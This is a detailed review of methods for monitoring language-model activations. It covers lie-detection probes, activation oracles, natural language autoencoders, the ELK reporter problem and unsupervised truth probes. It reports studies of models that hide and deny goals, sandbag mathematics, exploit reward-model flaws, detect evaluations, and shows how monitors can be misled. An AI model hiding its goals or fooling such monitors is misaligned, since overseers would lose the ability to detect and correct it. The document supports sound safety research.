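The researchers asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. They treated that option as the model's belief. They then asked the question again with a hint, an answer key that favoured a different option. They sampled up to 16 answers, looking for one that kept the original option and one that switched. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

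If $b$ is the elicited belief and $a$ the answer given with the hint, the label marks a conflict when

$$a \neq b$$

Suppose a model says in all ten neutral trials that the capital of France is Lyon. If it says Lyon again despite a hint, the answer is wrong but honest. If it switches to Paris because of a hint, the answer is right but conflicts with its belief. Comparing answers with the model's elicited beliefs separates lies from honest mistakes, which neither an answer key nor an instruction to lie can do reliably.

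But the method infers the model's beliefs from its behaviour. Ten identical answers show only that the model's output is highly consistent, so the method would count firm errors, like the 100 in the thousand questions, as beliefs. It would also count a lie that the model tells every time, because it assumes that the neutral question gives the model no reason to lie. The test also doesn't cover subjects on which the model is unsure, because it keeps only the consistent answers.

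The method also assumes that the hint changes the model's answer but not its belief. A person who sees an answer key may sincerely change their mind, and a model might do something similar. Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up question partly avoids this problem by asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If the model switched its answer, the true reply is "no" even if the key persuaded it. The probe's success then shows that it can detect a false claim about the hint's influence, but not that the switched answer was a lie.

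For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the small-transformer probe scored close to the maximum, but so did the model's own probabilities for the two replies, which require no probe. The probe scored clearly higher than those probabilities only on some other models, including the smallest, so this test gives limited evidence that reading activations helps.

In a test with real-world lies, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, and a language model from another developer judged the answers. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Excluding answers that the judge did not consider clearly truthful or clearly deceptive made the test easier. The test also rests on the assumption that the models had learned the facts they denied.

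Researchers can also train a belief into a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so the words alone don't show whether it is a lie.

On five of the eight versions, the probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the versions, had found their own probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor had not, which excluded ambiguous cases. The model's own reply probabilities again did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

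The probe scored lowest, at 0.63, on a version of the model trained to underperform in mathematics. Its score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that, without the example, the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal, but a low score could also mean that the probe had failed.

Another version had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character free users meet may "believe" that it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe would have no conflict between belief and statement to detect. An auditor who questioned this model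 only as a free user would probably miss the goal.

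## Monitors that answer in sentences

Every probe described so far outputs a number for a property that researchers chose in advance. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, but can't guess which one, would need a separate probe for each possibility. Several groups have therefore trained monitors that take in activations and write text about them.

Such a monitor is itself a language model, usually a copy of the primary with some further training. Finding labels is the hard part, because nobody knows how to write a correct description of a vector of several thousand numbers for the monitor to learn. The three designs below train on substitute labels that are easier to collect.

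### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained monitors on questions that the primary's input text already answers. They run the primary on a text, such as a film review, and save its activations at some of the tokens. The monitor, which they call an oracle, then gets a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved vector, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, they add the saved vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $r$, after rescaling it to the same length:

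$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Training pushes the oracle's written answer towards the known one. Some questions are about instructions in the primary's system prompt, and others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the remaining task, the oracle writes up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. That task needs no human labelling, because any text supplies both the activations and the answer. The full mixture had about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

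Because the answers are in the text, an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text and answering from that, a shortcut called text inversion. Answers produced this way don't show how the primary processed the text. The answer "positive" for the film review may well be correct, but a language model reading the review could have given the same answer. The task of writing the preceding tokens directly rewards text inversion.

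### Predictive concept decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), the monitor's words have to pass through a bottleneck. An encoder holds a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts. For each token's activation $a$, it calculates how strongly each concept is present, keeps the 16 highest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

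A decoder, an adapted copy of the primary, receives only $a'$ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions. An automated pipeline writes a short description of each concept, and a person can look up which concepts were active for any given answer.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text cut into pieces of 48 tokens. The primary, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations at the second 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16, $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$. The loss is the usual one for language models:

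$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a')$$

The web provides almost unlimited examples of this kind. These are outside labels, because the correct continuation is the text on the web page rather than what the primary would have written. The decoder can also use text inversion here, by recovering the middle piece and continuing it. Huang and colleagues got slightly worse results when they trained the decoder to match the primary's own predictions instead.

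They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on labels from the primary's behaviour in dialogues where it had assumed something about the user, such as their marital status. The dataset includes a dialogue only if the primary's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption. As with the beliefs that Hollinsworth and colleagues elicited, the label uses consistent behaviour as a sign of what the model believes.

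The decoder was tested on assumptions about gender and age, which were not in its training data. With enough pretraining, it did about as well as a decoder that reads the activations without a bottleneck. The active concepts can be hard to interpret, though. In one example, the primary had assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Natural language autoencoders

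Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a monitor that needs no questions. One copy of the primary, the verbaliser, takes a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector:

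$$\mathcal{L} = E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor trains directly on this error. The verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect.

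Every activation is its own label, so the supply of labels is again almost unlimited. The 2007 monitor that reproduced the state of its primary network had the same kind of target, but it did not use a description in words as an intermediate step.

Nothing in the loss requires the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could write out the input text. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%. The first labels are therefore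 another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that these introduce unknown biases.

The final descriptions don't seem to rely much on a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The verbaliser sometimes quotes the input text, but it can't copy all of it because the training texts were longer than the descriptions.

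### Asking for what the text leaves out

If the answer to a test question is in the input text, a monitor that reconstructs the text and a monitor that reads the primary's conclusions will both get it right. The test then has the same aliasing as the training data. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, during training, descriptions from the autoencoders became more informative on all five main evaluations. But they note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five.

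A better test is to ask the oracle for something that is in the primary but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The word wasn't in the prompts, and the oracle couldn't have learned it in training, because it had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified 59% of them and the best earlier method 52%.

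On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle, which reads activations, did worse than methods that use only the model's text. The best of these methods had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

They also trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". An oracle had to read the activations and name a fact about the person, such as their favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on the three open models and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, accuracy on the open models was about 5%. When asked directly, the open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. Perhaps a model retrieves most such facts only when a question calls for them, so the activations at the name don't contain them yet.

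In a harder test of the autoencoders, the primary was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from fabricated documents, about supposed flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems. It had also learned to exploit these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the motive behind such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an autoencoder.

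The text here didn't contain the motive, but the verbaliser had already learned it. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the fabricated documents. When it mentions reward-model flaws, it may be reading them from the activation, or it may have detected only the chocolate and supplied the rest from its training. An auditor looking for a hidden motive may not care which, but the secret-word result is cleaner evidence about the activation. Verbalisers for a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not reward models, which is some sign that the activation matters too.

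Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split the primary's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the activations there. They also built AObench, a set of oracle tests designed to resist text inversion. On its scale, where 0 is chance, replacing the old questions about system prompts with the new ones raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

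Bauer and colleagues also had the oracle predict text that the primary had written instead of web text. They expected this to help because the continuation would depend on what the primary was representing. On its own, the change raised the score only to 0.274, possibly because the primary's next few words are usually easy to guess from its previous ones, so text inversion still works. All the changes together, including activations from five layers, brought the score to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the main improvement is that the oracle is easier to use. Its answers are less vague and follow instructions better, although it still often makes things up.

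### Useful descriptions with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders also produce many false claims about the input text when describing Claude's activations. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

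In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the problem got worse. They scored the descriptions with three language-model judges. One judge saw only the description and used it to answer questions about the source text and the primary's behaviour. Another checked each claim against the source text. The third looked for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing.

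A judge can answer many questions from the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues also gave it descriptions of closely related texts. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different answers to "Who lent the book?" After the initial training on summaries, the judge typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the correct description as with the related one. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the descriptions were clearly more informative, with a ratio between three and eleven.

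The share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose too. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

The judges found the same combination in four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released:

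| Primary | Correct answers about the source text | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the primary. Many claims are about upcoming text, and the text so far may not support a prediction that the primary is in fact making. But this doesn't account for invented facts. One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

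Why would training reward such claims? The value of a claim $c$ to the verbaliser is the amount by which the error grows without it:

$$\lVert h - R(z \text{ without } c)\rVert^2 - \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

This can be positive for a false claim, because the reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's own descriptions, including its mistakes. Suppose the verbaliser often names the wrong king in descriptions of texts about Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn that the name indicates such texts, and the false claim then helps it rebuild the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims.

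Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different initial training reconstructed activations about equally well, though some gave much less plausible descriptions than others.

The reconstruction loss can also fail to reward true information. The best reconstruction for a description is based on the average of all the activations that fit it, just as the ideal monitor in the first section outputs an average label. If all activations have length 1, the smallest possible error is

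$$2 - 2\,\lVert E[h \mid z]\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the two that remain, left and right, average to zero. The error is still 2, so the description gets no credit even though it is true and informative.

Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trained it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now identifies the source as "right" and is rewarded. On the three models, this method kept most of the gain in usefulness, and unsupported claims increased less. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still reward unsupported wording, since it doesn't check claims against the text either.

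### How much confidence to place in an answer

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways for an auditor to tell which of an oracle's answers to trust. The tests used the secret-word game, where every answer is clearly right or wrong, and covered four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method. The oracles named the right word 17% to 65% of the time.

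The most obvious method, asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal on any of the four. On two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both its correct answer and its wrong one. That oracle's ratings were higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones.

Asking the same question 20 times and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence score worked much better. It gave 75% for the correct answer in the example and 10% for the wrong one. Of the methods that let the oracle answer freely, this one was the best calibrated. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to choose how random to make the sampling. Having the oracle choose from a list of the 20 possible words worked better still, but an auditor rarely has such a list.

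Agreement between samples is also output consistency, but the oracle's rather than the primary's, and it has the same weakness, as the figures from Bauer and colleagues show. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word game. When they kept only answers on which at least 80% of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items were left. Out of 1,000 items, this filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 right ones. The 11 are firm errors, like those in the thousand questions, and further sampling is unlikely to expose them.

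An oracle can also be consistently biased. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had useful information that its written answers didn't show.

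Karvonen and colleagues had not trained their oracles to express uncertainty, so the poor confidence ratings are not surprising. Developers could train for it by scoring an oracle's answers and using the scores as labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did for ordinary questions. But scoring the answers requires knowing what the activations contain, and researchers mostly know that only when they have planted the information. The confidence ratings might then be reliable for planted secret words but not for what an auditor wants to find.

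### From predictions to explanations

Huang and colleagues, who developed such monitors, give a good argument for them. Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations has a natural training signal, because anyone can run the model and check the prediction. The monitors can therefore be trained and tested on far more examples than people could explain by hand.

Text also has practical advantages over a score. People can read it without knowing in advance what to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the verbaliser had been describing the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They add that other language models can search and summarise the descriptions, so one monitor can use another's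 output. For now, writing hundreds of tokens about each activation is too slow to do for every token of a long transcript.

A monitor can predict behaviour well and still explain it wrongly. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually says it is protecting the user, while Huang and colleagues' decoder cites legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, and the researchers suggest that liability may be a hidden factor in the refusal. Both explanations predict a refusal, so the refusal itself can't show which is right. The active concepts can't show this either, because the decoder gets its answer from them and they may have played no part in the refusal. A better test would be to see whether the model still refuses when a request is dangerous but carries no legal risk, or when the liability concepts are suppressed.

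People can make this worse by rewarding a monitor for explanations they find convincing. The monitor may then learn to write what they expect, which is one form of the reporter problem discussed in the next section.

The same difficulty affects the autoencoders' most widely reported use, which is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

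Nobody can check these figures against what Claude suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. Text inversion could also produce this result, because the verbaliser is a copy of a model that recognises well-known tests and might recover part of the text and draw its own conclusion. In ordinary use, two of 50 programming conversations were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. A useful baseline would be a language model that reads the same text and judges whether it looks like a test.

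The researchers also derived a vector from prompts announcing a test and added it to Claude's activations. The descriptions then mentioned evaluation more often, and subtracting the vector made them mention it less often. So the verbaliser can detect changes along this direction, but that doesn't show that its mentions of evaluation are correct when nobody has altered the activations.

Editing a description gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether a particular claim matters to the primary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the description $z$ of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" to get $z'$, and ran both through the reconstructor. They then added a multiple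 of the difference to Claude's activation at that token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\bigl(R(z') - R(z)\bigr)$$

Claude now gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely. This suggests the claim about the reward described something Claude was using. However, Claude's choice of even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

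## Monitors trained without the primary network's behaviour

Before anyone had built monitors that answer questions about a language model's activations, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) used an imaginary vault to explain the risk that such a monitor would give the answers people expect.

### The diamond in the vault

The vault contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system controls them. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. It searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

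Some sequences of actions might hide a theft by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, so that nobody watching the video could tell. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a monitor they call the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

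People produce the reporter's training labels by watching the videos and answering the question. A weaker AI operates the vault in these videos, so that any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in situations that people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both perform perfectly in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers "no" if it is in a robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

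| Situation | Predicted video | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering | Obvious photograph of a diamond | No | No | No |
| Perfect tampering | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set can include only situations like those in the top three rows, where people know the answer. The two reporters give the same answers in all of them, which makes this a case of aliasing. If the people who label the videos make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The system would then choose its actions using a reporter that reports no problem whenever tampering is good enough to fool a person.

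A monitor trained on the primary network's behaviour can fail in a similar way, by reporting what the primary will do. The predictor's behaviour is its predicted video, so such a monitor might only report whether a diamond will appear on camera. It would be wrong about the photograph, which a person would recognise. If a language model says something true that most people disbelieve, a monitor that simulates people would label the statement false, while a monitor that follows the model's output would label it true. If the model tells a lie that everyone believes, both monitors would label it true.

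### Two remedies and a contest entry

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct label. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. If a reporter simulates this viewer, its answer will not match the operator's label.

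But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough viewer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would fit the operator's labels and still miss any tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend what people understand, but there would still be a limit, because a predictor may learn things by training that take much more work to discover and explain in human terms.

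Penalising the reporter for the amount of computation it uses might also help. The human simulator has to work through a person's whole understanding of the scene to answer a single question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. However, translation gets harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, finding the diamond may require combining an enormous number of variables. Simulating a person might not require a similar increase in computation, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think that a training set with sufficiently hard problems might still favour the direct translator, but they leave the question open.

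The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an idea from a later contest on the problem. It uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond in place and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

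All these objections show that a method could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject one as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. A linear probe is presumably far too simple to simulate a person, but a probe on a language model may not have to, because the model may already represent what various people believe and the probe could read that representation.

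### Searching for truth without labels

A monitor trained without labels can't learn mistakes from human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one way to train such a monitor, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, they wrote a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". One pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A frozen language model read both texts. Burns and colleagues then subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe couldn't just detect the last word. Finally, they trained a linear probe $p$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

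$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one, which requires an answer key. (They also outline a way to settle the question without labels, by using statements joined with "and".)

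Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the label-free probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to encourage the model to continue with wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the label-free probe's accuracy was 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them. This result is expected if the probe detects the model's internal information about the correct answer rather than predicting its output. But most of the other models weren't misled by the examples, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

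### Other features that fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth isn't the only property that satisfies this loss. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and write $h$ for its value, 1 or 0. Now let $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The loss is

$$\bigl[h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

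So a probe that outputs whether the number of letters is even has a perfect loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute this from the activations, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what training finds.

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, as it read film reviews. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes trained with the loss above instead identified the added word every time.

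It is slightly surprising that a linear probe can do this, because the added word is the same in both halves of a pair. A probe that used only that word would give both halves the same score, and its loss could not fall below 0.2. The probe must have used some combination of the added word and the answer "positive" or "negative", so the model's activations must have contained such a combination.

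Another version of the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion hard to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer being tested.

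This simpler explanation doesn't explain the results of an experiment in which Alice gave no opinion on the question being tested. The task was to name the topic of a text. Examples earlier in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The ones that followed Alice resemble the human simulator, although they follow a fictional character rather than the people who would check the answers.

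Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency conditions won't solve the problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are also largely consistent, so a search for consistent features could find any of them.

The consistency condition may not matter much, since principal component analysis gave similar answers without it. That method finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, so label-free probes seem to depend on truth being the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair.

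### Label-free methods since 2025

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with fine-tuning. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ measures how well the language model can predict each label from all the others, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels one at a time. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

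This method worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for answering questions about common misconceptions and checking solutions to school mathematics problems. It was right 80% of the time when the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people.

The method's search can only find a concept the model already has, and it tends to pick one that makes the labels easy to predict from each other. Wen and colleagues showed this limit with an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When the method labelled which poem in a pair was better, it matched this person's preferences no more often than guessing would. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

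Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make such methods look too good, because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built test sets without these advantages and tried several methods on Llama models, including one that uses the loss of Burns and colleagues. They also tested a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. This is a simple version of the reporter's training, with labels for easy questions and none for hard ones.

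Some of the new tests added a distraction to mathematics solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with the solution. The most prominent distractions reduced performance the most. Other tests used political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, most methods still sorted the statements by leaning.

Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced data using sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or all were harmless in training. A developer looking for rare attacks would have similar data but wouldn't know what proportion was harmless. The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, so a good monitor should give them middling scores.

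None of the methods was reliable on any of these three problems. Combining several label-free detectors, or combining label-free training with labels for easy questions, helped only partly. The probes failed even with some help from answer keys. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where the Burns loss worked best on unmodified mathematics problems, and for the fully label-free probes they chose whichever end of the scale gave the higher AUROC.

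Results can also vary between runs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) repeated Burns and colleagues' search 100 times on Gemma 3. In 70 of the runs, the probe correctly classified at least 90% of a separate set of factual questions. The study analysed only those 70, but selecting them this way required labelled questions.

### Labels from a written policy

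Safety monitors that look for harmful requests are trained to predict whether a text breaks a policy. People can label texts for this without running the primary network, because the labels do not depend on what the network knows.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons and half were harmless. Claude models wrote all of them, following a document that lists what is and isn't allowed. To build Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists select and label short requests. Some of the harmless requests, such as one to explain how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, resembled harmful ones.

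These labels are easier to obtain than labels for confidence or honesty because they describe the text. Two specialists can read the same request, compare it with the policy and discuss any disagreement. The label also stays the same when the developer changes the primary network. Confidence labels can change, because one model may answer a question correctly nine times in ten and another only four times in ten. Honesty labels depend on the model's beliefs, and Farquhar and colleagues say there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows.

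Developers can also generate harmful examples that people would struggle to recognise. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues translated some prompts into other languages and put others into code. A person might not be able to read the result, but whoever ran the pipeline that disguised the request knows what it was and can supply the label, as the operator of the vault supplies the answers. This method has the same weakness, since it covers only disguises that the developers thought of.

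It isn't always clear from the text whether a request is harmful, though. A company testing its own defences and a criminal may send the same request, and a policy has to treat them alike or rely on other information. Disguising a request can also change its meaning. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack requests as stories, they used another automated check to make sure the replies were still harmful.

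### Cost and accuracy

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that running a separate, smaller Claude model as a safety filter adds about 25% to the computation required. They put the figure for a linear probe at about 0.1%, but this is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The better probes detected harmful prompts about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much computation as the primary network. A retrained copy of the primary network's last layer, which adds about 4% (also an illustrative figure), worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25%.

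The retrained last layer had similar test results to some fully trained classifiers, but did worse than them on examples like those in its training data. It apparently generalised better because it was built on a larger model. A developer who compared the classifiers only on examples like the training data would have underestimated the retrained layer.

A probe can also decide which prompts a more expensive classifier needs to check. If the probe costs $C_1$, the classifier costs $C_2$ and the probe passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is

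$$C_1 + f\,C_2$$

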